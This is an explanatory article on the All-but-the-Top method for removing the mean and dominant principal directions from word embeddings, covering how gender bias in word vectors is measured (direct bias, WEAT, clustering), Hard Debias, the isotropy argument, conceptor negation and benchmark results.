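# All-but-the-Top: removing dominant directions from word embeddings and what it does to gender associations

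## What are word vectors, and how is gender association in them measured?

All-but-the-Top is a post-processing step for word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language-processing programs. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath published it in 2018. The method subtracts the average word vector from every vector in a vocabulary, then deletes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Those directions largely reflect how often a word occurs, which also distorts common measures of how strongly a word is associated with "he" or "she". Researchers have therefore asked whether deleting the directions makes word vectors less gender-biased. A gender score can fall while the gender information stays in the vectors, and a method that does remove the information may make the vectors less useful for the language tasks they are normally used for.

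In this literature, "bias" means that a word whose definition doesn't specify a gender, such as "nurse" or "engineer", is statistically associated more with one gender than the other. The measures below treat gender as only male or female, and the studies behind them use English text.

### From text to vectors

A word vector, or static embedding, is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Most of the vectors used in research on gender associations come from two programs, Google's word2vec and Stanford's GloVe.

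word2vec learns by prediction. In its skip-gram form, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended and sped up, the program moves through a text and uses each word's vector to predict the words a few places to either side. It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that the true neighbours become more probable. Computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step would be slow, so Mikolov and colleagues substitute an easier exercise, negative sampling. The program receives one real neighbour and a few words drawn at random (two to five are enough with a large text) and learns to tell the real one from the others. "Doctor" and "surgeon" share many neighbours, so training pushes their vectors towards the same region.

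GloVe starts from counts. Its inventors, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulate how many times each word *j* occurs near each word *i*, a number they write X_ij. They argue that meaning shows up best in ratios of such counts. In a text of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is only 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. To build these ratios into the geometry, GloVe fits vectors so that

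w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Each word has two vectors, w for when it is the central word and w̃ for when it is a neighbour. The two b terms are single numbers meant to absorb how common each word is overall, but frequency still affects the vectors. The fit gives less weight to rare pairs and ignores pairs that never occur together.

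A third program, fastText, extends word2vec by building a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of its spelling.

Differences between the vectors these programs produce correspond to relations between words, even though none of the programs uses a dictionary. When Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and added the vector for "France", the nearest word vector to the result was the one for "Paris".

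### Cosine, projection and principal components

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their dot product and cosine are both zero. Vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

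A projection measures how much of a vector lies along a chosen direction. Suppose the direction is g = (1, 0), which has length 1, and the vector is w = (3, 4). The component of w along g is w · g = 3. Subtracting it, w − (w · g)g, gives (0, 4), which has no component along g and is otherwise the same as w. All-but-the-Top and the best-known method for removing gender from word vectors both use this subtraction as their basic operation.

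Principal components are the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have their average at the origin. Their squared distances from the average add up to 18 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical one. The first principal component is therefore the horizontal direction, which accounts for 90% of the spread, and the second is the vertical. If the average is not at the origin, one normally subtracts it from every point first. The same procedure on 300-dimensional vectors gives 300 directions, in descending order of spread.

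### How gender enters

The arithmetic that links Madrid to Paris also produces stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of three million words and phrases, trained on Google News. They found that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Completing "father is to doctor as mother is to" with the same embedding gives "nurse".

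The analogies are striking but exaggerate a little. The usual procedure excludes the starting word as an answer because it would often be the closest match, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix. "Homemaker" is therefore the best of the remaining words. Their projections of occupation words onto the difference between "she" and "he" do not have this problem. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lie furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the stereotype ratings of US crowd workers. They also agreed closely (0.81) with positions in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, so the pattern does not depend on one newspaper collection or one program.

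Counts of adjacent words would not have predicted all of this. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". The vectors depend on whole patterns of neighbouring words, so a word can acquire a gender lean from other words that often appear near "she" or "her".

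The gender associations of occupation words partly match the labour market. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.90 between the female association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini used different word lists and found a weaker correlation, 0.57, for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom.

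Programs built on word vectors may act on these associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students in which two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary; a ranking that relied on word vectors could put John's first. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, point to translation systems and hiring aids. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, measured the effect in a program trained on ordinary GloVe vectors to work out which person a pronoun refers to. On one type of test sentence, it scored 77.7 out of 100 when the right answer fitted the occupational stereotype and 48.2 when the answer went against the stereotype.

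Current language models mostly use contextual embeddings, which are computed for each word in its sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". Static vectors remain useful in computational social science, where researchers study the associations in a body of text. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) cites several such projects, including one in which the gender association of occupation words in historical texts correlated with the percentage of women in those occupations over time. In such work, a distorted score leads to a wrong conclusion about society, even if no automated decision depends on it.

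### The gender direction and direct bias

To measure a lean one needs something to measure it against. The difference between "he" and "she" would serve, but any single pair carries baggage: "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combine ten pairs:

- woman and man
- girl and boy
- she and he
- mother and father
- daughter and son
- gal and guy
- female and male
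- her and his
- herself and himself
- Mary and John

They tested each pair on words that crowd workers had named as male or female by definition, assigning each word to the closer member of the pair. Accuracy ranged from 75% (Mary and John) to 93% (herself and himself, daughter and son).

The ten difference vectors are not parallel, but one direction accounts for most of their variation. This first principal component, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g. The calculation centres each pair on its own midpoint, which leaves half the difference between the two words on either side. Subtracting the average of all ten differences instead would have removed much of the shared difference that the method is meant to find.

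Direct bias is the size of a gender-neutral word's component along g. For a set N of such words, Bolukbasi and colleagues average it:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) × the sum over w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean, and as c approaches 0, a slight lean counts almost as much as a strong one. With c = 1 and 327 occupation words, the Google News vectors scored 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues take as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Two directions chosen at random in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the typical occupation word leans more than chance would produce, but less than twice as much. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how much the words differ, from those that barely lean to those at the extremes, like "homemaker".

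### Hard Debias

The same paper introduced the removal method now generally known as Hard Debias, which most later work builds on or criticizes. The method requires g and a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to choose 218 such words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", then trained a classifier on them to find more. This gave them 6,449 gender-specific words among the three million, and they treated all the others as neutral.

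The next step, neutralising, subtracts from each neutral word its component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w becomes (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

If g is (1, 0) and a neutral word has the vector (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the word's component along g gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1). Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that normalising vectors to length 1 was unnecessary.

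A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words have opposite components along g and identical components in every other direction. Every neutralised word is then equally close to both. Without this step, "babysit" could remain closer to "grandmother" even after losing its own gender component, because the two grandparent words also differ in other respects. However, equalising also erases distinctions such as the legal sense of "grandfather", as in grandfathering a regulation, which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer variant that removes less of the gender component so as to change the vectors less, but it reduced stereotypes less.

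In their main test, they generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the relation between "she" and "he" and had ten crowd workers judge each pair. A majority judged 19% of the pairs stereotyped before Hard Debias and 6% after. The word vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, going from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two word similarity tests and staying at 57.0 on an analogy test.

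Neutralising a word sets its vector's component along g to zero, so its direct bias is always zero, whatever else the vector contains. Direct bias therefore cannot show how well this method works, and assessing it requires measures that are not based on g.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues adapted theirs from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and faster responses when, say, female names share a key with family words indicate that the person associates the two. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It uses two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

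s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

If A holds career words and B family words, a positive s means that w lies closer to career. The effect size d then compares the target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In an example with invented numbers, "John" and "Paul" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and "Amy" and "Lisa" have −0.10 and −0.06. The means of the two pairs are 0.08 and −0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of all four numbers is about 0.082, so d is about 1.94.

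That is close to the maximum of 2 given in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the same work. The limit exists because the denominator is the standard deviation across both sets together, which includes the gap between them. If all the words within each set had the same association, the standard deviation would be half the gap, and d would be 2. Any variation within the sets increases the standard deviation and lowers d. Brunet and colleagues specify the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and lowers the maximum to 1.94 for sixteen target words.

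Dividing by the spread also makes d independent of scale. If the four associations in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.94. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate but is a poor measure of how far apart they are. The 2021 paper *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* proves that d reaches its extreme values only if all the words in X have the same association, and that a low d does not guarantee a low bias.

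The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and calculates the share of splits that produce a larger difference in total association than the original split. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits. In practice, according to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal distribution to the results and read the p-value from its tail.

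They ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from the psychological studies.

| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in GloVe | p in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.01 |

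By convention in psychology, a d above 0.8 is a large effect. The two columns of d are not comparable, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words and the denominator is the spread between those words, while the human test measures people. The 1.81 for careers and families means that eight male names and eight female names separate almost as cleanly as the formula allows.

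The choice of names matters a lot. When Sutton and colleagues repeated the career and family comparison with their own measure of association, the original sixteen names again showed a clear difference between male and female, but a much longer list of baby names showed only minor differences. A WEAT score describes the words on its lists and may not generalize to a whole vocabulary.

### The clustering test

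Direct bias and WEAT both compare words with explicitly gendered terms or names, but gender can also affect how close neutral words are to one another, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". They estimated that gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", based on how much of it disappears when the component along g is removed from both vectors.

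The clustering test from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), *Lipstick on a Pig*, checks for such groupings. Using the untreated vectors, Gonen and Goldberg exclude words on a list of inherently gendered terms, project the rest onto the difference between "he" and "she", and keep the 500 words furthest in each direction. Each word is labelled "male" or "female" and keeps that label even if its vector changes. They then take the treated vectors of the same 1,000 words and, without using the labels, sort them into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

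The score is the share of words whose group matches their label, or 100% minus that share if that is larger, because it is arbitrary which group counts as male. Wang and colleagues state this rule in their version of the test, which they call the neighbourhood metric. Scores run from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. The untreated Google News vectors scored 99.9%, and most of that separation remains after Hard Debias.

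The test picks up associations that come from a word's meaning as well as stereotypes. The most female-leaning words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "petite" and "sassy", but also "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which are linked with women more by meaning than by prejudice. An accuracy of 50% would mean that k-means no longer finds even these associations, so it is a demanding target, and perhaps an undesirable one for some uses of word vectors.

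## How does All-but-the-Top work?

Mu and Viswanath (2017) based *All-but-the-Top* on two regularities they found in every set of word vectors they tested, in several languages.

One is that word vectors do not average out to zero. If the three million vectors in the Google News word2vec embedding pointed in random directions, they would nearly cancel, and their mean would have a length of about 0.001. The mean vector μ actually has a length of 0.69, a third of the average length of the vectors themselves. Every word vector therefore contains a sizeable copy of the same vector. Mu and Viswanath measured this for several sets of 300-dimensional English vectors:

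| Vectors | Training text | Vocabulary | Average length | Length of μ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 3,000,000 | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| GloVe | Web pages | 2,196,017 | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| RAND-WALK | Wikipedia | 68,430 | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| CBOW | Wikipedia | 1,028,961 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Skip-gram | Wikipedia | 1,028,961 | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

CBOW, the other form of word2vec, predicts a word from its neighbours, which is the reverse of skip-gram. RAND-WALK is a training method derived from a mathematical model of how text is generated.

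The shared vector μ raises the cosine similarity of unrelated words. If two words have vectors of average length that share only μ, with their remaining parts at right angles to each other and to μ, their dot product is the squared length of μ. In the Google News vectors, where μ has length 0.69 and the average length is 2.04, their cosine would be (0.69/2.04)², or 0.11. In the skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia, it would be 0.29.

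The other regularity is that the vectors spread unevenly even after μ is subtracted. The share of variance falls almost exponentially over the first few principal components and then levels off, whereas an even spread would give each of the 300 directions a three-hundredth of the variance. Mu and Viswanath identify roughly ten dominant directions from this pattern.

### The algorithm

All-but-the-Top takes the word vectors v(w) for a vocabulary V and a single setting, D, the number of directions to delete.

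1. Compute the mean vector and subtract it from every word vector:

   μ = (1/|V|) × the sum over w in V of v(w)

   ṽ(w) = v(w) − μ

2. Find the principal components u1, u2, …, ud of the centred vectors ṽ(w), in descending order of variance.

3. Subtract the components along the first D of them:

   v′(w) = ṽ(w) − the sum over i = 1 to D of (u_i · v(w)) u_i

The third step is the projection that Hard Debias uses to neutralise a word, with u1 to uD in place of the gender direction. But these directions come only from the spread of the vocabulary, so the algorithm needs no list of gendered words and treats "brother" exactly as it treats "engineer". It also doesn't need the original text or any retraining, so one can apply it to downloaded vectors. Each processed vector still has 300 numbers, but with D = 3 the vectors vary in only 297 directions.

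As a rule of thumb, Mu and Viswanath set D to about d/100, where d is the number of dimensions. This gives 3 for 300-dimensional vectors. They used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe. They also trained vectors with up to 1,000 dimensions and again found consistent improvements on their tests. They acknowledge that the best D depends on the training method, its settings, the text and the task.

The rule does not follow from the variance curve. If about ten directions dominate, deleting two or three leaves most of them in place. Mu and Viswanath justify the smaller number by performance on language tasks, and chose it without reference to gender. A study of gender bias that uses D = 2 or D = 3 therefore tests a setting that suits tasks such as word similarity, and a different D could affect gender scores differently.

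### Centred or uncentred vectors

Step 3 starts from the centred vector ṽ(w) but subtracts the components of the original vector v(w) along u1 to uD. Since v(w) = ṽ(w) + μ, this subtracts the mean's components along those directions a second time, after step 1 has already removed them. Each processed vector therefore has a component of −(u_i · μ) along each u_i, where one would expect zero. This offset is the same for every word, so the processed vectors again share a common vector.

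A small example makes the difference visible. Four words have the vectors (5, 1), (−1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0). Their mean is (2, 1), and centring turns them into (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose first principal component is the horizontal direction. With D = 1, three versions of the last step treat the third and fourth words as follows:

| Version of step 3 | (2, 2) becomes | (2, 0) becomes | Cosine |
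|---|---|---|---|
| Centred vector minus its own components | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Centred vector minus the original vector's components (Mu and Viswanath's formula) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.6 |
| Original vector minus the centred vector's components | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.71 |

Only the version in the top row deletes the horizontal direction entirely, which is what Mu and Viswanath describe in words. The example exaggerates the problem because the mean is large compared with the other differences between the two words. In real vectors, the offset from the printed formula is never longer than μ, and it is much shorter if μ is nearly perpendicular to the deleted directions.

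The difference between the two words is (0, 2) in all three rows, so methods that use only differences between vectors, such as k-means without rescaling, give the same result with every version. Direct bias and WEAT are computed from cosines, which do change.

Later researchers and programmers have not settled on one version. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) restates the algorithm with the centred vector in both places. A short program by the GitHub user lgalke follows the printed formula. In the comments, another user reported that an early draft of the program had cut accuracy on an analogy test from 75.37% to 59.45%, because of a different mistake. lgalke then switched to the version in the bottom row of the table, which behaved as expected in that user's test, and finally to the printed formula after checking the paper.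 Analogies depend largely on differences between vectors, so an analogy test is a poor way to detect a leftover mean, and it is unsurprising that the bottom-row version passed. Because these versions differ, two studies that both report using All-but-the-Top may have computed their gender scores from slightly different vectors.

### Which words determine the mean and the directions

Mu and Viswanath define μ and the principal components over the whole vocabulary, counting each word once regardless of how often it occurs in the text. Most of the three million entries in the Google News embedding are rare words and phrases, so μ and the components mainly reflect those.

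Mu and Viswanath apparently used only common words to estimate the directions in their experiments, according to a footnote by Liu and colleagues that cites personal communication. Liu and colleagues did the same in their own method, using words that occur at least 200 times in a 2015 copy of Wikipedia. The resulting transformation is still applied to every word. Liu and colleagues restricted the words to save computing time and were somewhat surprised that this also improved their results, perhaps because common words have more reliable vectors.

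Someone who applies the published algorithm to all three million entries may therefore remove different directions than those removed to produce the published results. The choice of vocabulary matters especially if the dominant directions correlate with word frequency, because leaving out rare words also narrows the range of frequencies.

### The isotropy argument

Mu and Viswanath support the two operations with a mathematical argument based on the model behind RAND-WALK, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed in 2016. In that model, a vector c represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. Each word w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), so words whose vectors point the same way as c are more likely. To turn these quantities into probabilities that add up to 1, one divides them by their total, the partition function:

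Z(c) = the sum over w in V of exp(c · v(w))

The model assumes that word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. Z(c) is then nearly the same for every c of length 1. Mu and Viswanath turn this into a measure of isotropy:

I = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)), over all c of length 1

The measure I ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly isotropic. For two words that share the vector (1, 0), Z(c) is largest when c points the same way and smallest when c points the opposite way, and I is 0.14. If the two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their mean is zero and I rises to 0.65. Adding two more words at (0, 1) and (0, −1) spreads the vectors more evenly and raises I to 0.99.

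The same two improvements follow from expanding the exponential function as exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + …, which gives

Z(c) = |V| + the sum of c · v(w) + ½ × the sum of (c · v(w))² + …

The second term equals |V| times c · μ. It is largest when c points along μ and smallest when c points the opposite way. If one ignores all later terms, then

I ≈ (1 − ‖μ‖) / (1 + ‖μ‖)

which equals 1 only if the mean vector is zero. This is the argument for centring.

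Once the mean is zero, the second term vanishes and the third decides. Divided by |V|, it is half the variance of the word vectors along c. Writing λ_min and λ_max for the variance along the weakest and strongest directions, one gets

I ≈ (1 + ½λ_min) / (1 + ½λ_max)

This equals 1 only if the variance is the same in every direction, which makes the spectrum (the variances in descending order) flat. Deleting the strongest directions lowers λ_max and so increases I.

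Mu and Viswanath call the approximation very coarse, and its results differ widely from their measurements. With ‖μ‖ = 0.69, the formula with only the first two terms gives an isotropy of 0.18 for word2vec, against a measured 0.7. For GloVe, where ‖μ‖ is 3.15, it gives −0.52, which is impossible for a ratio of two positive numbers. The expansion is accurate only when c · v(w) is small. For a GloVe vector of average length that points along c, c · v(w) is 8.3. The first three terms of the series then add up to 44, but exp(8.3) is about 4,000. The derivation gives a reason to try centring and deletion, but it cannot predict how much either will help.

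Deletion reduces the variance along u1 through uD to zero, so the strongest directions become the weakest. The other directions keep their unequal variances, so deletion doesn't completely flatten the spectrum either. The approximate ratio rises because its denominator shrinks by more than its numerator.

To measure isotropy directly, Mu and Viswanath calculated Z(c) for a limited set of directions, the eigenvectors of the matrix VᵀV. Here V stands for the matrix that has one word vector in each row, and the eigenvectors are its principal directions without centring. The scores rose after processing:

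| Vectors | Isotropy before | Isotropy after |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| GloVe | 0.065 | 0.6 |

They also drew 1,000 directions at random and found that Z(c) varied less after processing.

The increases are large, but the scores are probably too high. The tested directions may miss the ones where Z(c) is smallest or largest, which can only make the ratio look closer to 1 than it is. The measure also depends on vector length. Shrinking (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to a tenth of their length raises I from 0.65 to 0.995, although they still point in opposite directions. GloVe's low starting score is therefore partly due to its long vectors, and removing components raises the score partly by shortening them. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a rise in I does not necessarily mean better similarity scores or different gender scores.

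The low starting scores also conflict with the 2016 model's assumption that word vectors are isotropic. Mu and Viswanath relax this assumption and show that the model still roughly accounts for such vectors if they are isotropic around a point a short distance from the origin, within a low-dimensional subspace.

### Why delete the strongest directions?

All-but-the-Top deletes the directions of greatest variance, which reverses the usual practice. People normally use principal components to compress data, keeping the strongest directions and discarding the weakest as noise. For example, latent semantic analysis, an older technique for representing words and documents, keeps the first few hundred components.

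The reversal makes sense if the largest differences between word vectors have little to do with meaning. Liu and colleagues explain the effect on similarity by writing each vector in terms of its principal components. For two vectors of length 1, with components β1, β2, … and β′1, β′2, …, the cosine is

β1β′1 + β2β′2 + β3β′3 + …

A direction along which both words have large components can outweigh many others in this sum. Suppose two words have the components (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.36, all of it from the first direction, so deleting that direction reduces it to zero. Deletion can also increase similarity. Two words with the components (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine of 0.28 before deletion and 1 afterwards. Whether these changes improve the embeddings depends on what the first direction encodes. Mu and Viswanath found that the leading directions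 reflect word frequency to a significant degree, and Liu and colleagues argue that frequency is unrelated to meaning.

The idea has a precedent in Bullinaria and Levy's *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (2012). They counted which words appear next to each other in about two billion words of British web pages. For each pair among some 50,000 words, they recorded how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict, or zero if they occurred together less often than chance would predict. They then computed the principal components of this table by singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into directions of decreasing strength.

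Leaving out the first 100 components improved performance on all four of their tests: choosing synonyms, telling related words from unrelated ones, and two ways of sorting words into categories. They concluded that the components with the highest variance are the most contaminated by things other than word meaning. Function words such as "the" and "of" were an obvious possible cause, so they removed 201 of them from the corpus and repeated the analysis. The pattern of results was very similar, so function words alone are unlikely to be the cause.

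Bullinaria and Levy also looked at how many components to leave out. When they split the text into twelve parts and tested each separately, the best number was at least 20 for every task but otherwise varied considerably. With the full text, leaving out 660 components produced a perfect score on the synonym test but was far from the best setting for the other tests. They warn against tuning a method on a single task, which also applies to choosing D.

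The parallel is limited because their table had no negative entries and they used up to several thousand components, whereas word2vec and GloVe produce a few hundred numbers, positive and negative, for each word.

Mu and Viswanath also cite more direct forerunners. In 2016, Sahlgren and colleagues subtracted the mean from word representations. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, removed one dominant direction from sentence vectors. They represented each sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors, giving frequent words less weight. They then found the strongest direction across a collection of sentences and subtracted each sentence's component along it. In their theoretical model, some words, like "and", appear regardless of the topic, partly because of a shared direction.

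That direction depends on the collection. Mu and Viswanath point out that it may capture what news articles have in common if the collection is a set of headlines, or what tweets have in common if it is a set of tweets. All-but-the-Top instead finds its directions once, from the vocabulary, and removes the same ones whatever the vectors are used for later.

### Conceptor negation, a softer version

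All-but-the-Top either removes a direction completely or leaves it unchanged. With D = 3, it removes the third direction and keeps the fourth, even if the two have almost the same variance. Khodak and colleagues objected in 2018 that such a method is liable to remove too little noise or too much information. Liu and colleagues cite this objection and developed conceptor negation in response. Their method shrinks every direction, with the largest reductions in the directions with the most variance.

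A conceptor is a matrix C that reproduces typical vectors x from a collection while keeping its own entries small. It minimises

the average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

The first part is small if C leaves the vectors almost unchanged, and the second is small if C has small entries. The setting α, called the aperture, determines the balance between them. The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is now the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and R is the average of v(w)v(w)ᵀ over the words. R records how strongly the vectors extend in each direction. C preserves the directions in which they extend furthest and suppresses the rest. Conceptor negation does the opposite by multiplying every word vector by I − C.

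Both methods have the same structure once the vectors have a mean of zero, as Liu and colleagues show. One expresses a vector in terms of its principal components, multiplies each component by a factor, and converts the result back. The methods differ only in the factor for direction i:

- All-but-the-Top: 0 if i is at most D, and 1 otherwise
- Conceptor negation: α⁻² / (σ_i + α⁻²)

Here σ_i is the average squared component of the word vectors along direction i, which equals the variance if the mean is zero. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, so α⁻² is 0.25. With invented values of σ_i, the factors compare like this:

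| Direction | σ_i | All-but-the-Top, D = 3 | Conceptor negation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.96 |

The third and fourth directions are now treated nearly equally, and no direction is removed completely. At α = 0 the vectors would not change, and as α grows without limit they would all shrink to zero.

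Conceptor negation also handles the mean differently. The algorithm does not subtract μ, and Liu and colleagues estimate R from the uncentred vectors. The mean therefore adds to σ_i in whatever directions it points, and the method shrinks it along with everything else. For the Google News vectors, a direction along μ would have a σ of at least 0.69², or 0.48, and conceptor negation would keep at most about a third of it. For GloVe the corresponding figure is 2.5%. (Both calculations use the lengths for the full vocabulary, whereas Liu and colleagues used common words.)

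The same α has a much stronger effect on longer vectors. Judging by the average vector lengths, the mean σ_i over all 300 directions is at least 0.014 for word2vec and 0.23 for GloVe. At those values the factor would be 0.95 for word2vec and 0.52 for GloVe. Conceptor negation thus avoids the choice of D but requires choosing α. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, conceptor negation with α = 2 worked better than All-but-the-Top on most word-similarity tests for both sets of vectors.

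Bullinaria and Levy had also tested a softer alternative to deleting components. They used a weighting, proposed by Caron in 2001, that raises the strength of each component to a power P. At P = 1 the components keep their usual strength, and smaller values remove most of the difference in strength between the strongest components and the rest. A power of 0.25 improved results on all four tests, and the best results with this weighting did not differ significantly from the best with deletion.

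*Causally Denoise Word Embeddings Using Half-Sibling Regression* (2019) places All-but-the-Top and conceptor negation in a wider family of methods that flatten the spectrum to make word vectors more isotropic. Conceptor negation can also target gender specifically. If one computes R from a list of gendered words instead of the general vocabulary, the same formula suppresses the directions in which those words extend furthest.

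## Are the processed vectors still useful?

All-but-the-Top usually leaves word vectors as good as before, or slightly better, for comparing the meanings of words and sentences. The processed vectors sometimes do worse as input to a text classifier. These results matter for the gender question because any method can lower a gender score by destroying information. Random vectors, for example, would show almost no association between "nurse" and "she", but they would be useless. If the processed vectors still perform well on ordinary tasks, a lower gender score is probably not due to a general loss of information.

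### The original before-and-after tests

Mu and Viswanath compared original and processed vectors on five kinds of task:

- In word similarity tests, people rate how alike two words are. The score is the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosines of the word vectors.
- In concept categorisation, k-means sorts words such as "bear" and "cat" into groups. The score is the percentage of words that end up in the right category.
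- Analogy tests ask for a missing word, as in "Houston is to Texas as Chicago is to". The score is the percentage of right answers.
- In sentence similarity tests, the average of a sentence's word vectors represents the sentence. The score is the correlation between the cosines of sentence pairs and human ratings.
- In text classification, a neural network learns to label sentences or reviews, for example as positive or negative. The score is its accuracy.

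The averages for word similarity and text classification below are calculations from their individual results.

| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (SimLex) | 44.20 | 45.10 | 40.83 | 44.97 |
| Word similarity (average of seven tests) | 60.73 | 61.68 | 59.44 | 61.86 |
| Concept categorisation (Battig) | 71.97 | 81.71 | 86.59 | 86.59 |
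| Analogies | 72.93 | 73.44 | 76.89 | 77.15 |
| Sentence similarity (average of 20 tests) | 60.88 | 61.45 | 49.19 | 56.76 |
| Text classification (average of 20 results) | 73.25 | 74.55 | 72.23 | 74.63 |

GloVe gained more than word2vec on most tasks. On sentence similarity, GloVe accounts for nearly all of the average four-point improvement that Mu and Viswanath report. GloVe also started with a much lower isotropy score, so it had more to gain if the isotropy argument is right.

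The length of the mean vector alone does not predict the gain. RAND-WALK and word2vec have similar ratios of the mean vector's length to the average vector length (0.31 and 0.34), but RAND-WALK gained 4.4 points on the seven similarity tests and word2vec only 1.0. TSCCA, another set of English vectors, has a ratio of 0.18 and gained 0.1 points.

The largest gain in the table, almost ten points on Battig, is less impressive than it looks. The test has only 83 words, so the gain amounts to about eight words. The groups k-means finds can also depend on where its centres start, and Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not document their starting points well. In their own test, they started every run from the averages of the true categories. This builds part of the answer into the test, but equally for all vectors. With these starting points, All-but-the-Top improved scores on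 two larger sets of words by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

The text classification results cover five datasets, four types of neural network and two sets of vectors, which makes 40 comparisons. Mu and Viswanath report an improvement in 34 of them, although their table contains 33 improvements and seven declines. For each comparison, they let D, the number of directions removed, vary from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, which favours the processed vectors even if the processing has no real effect.

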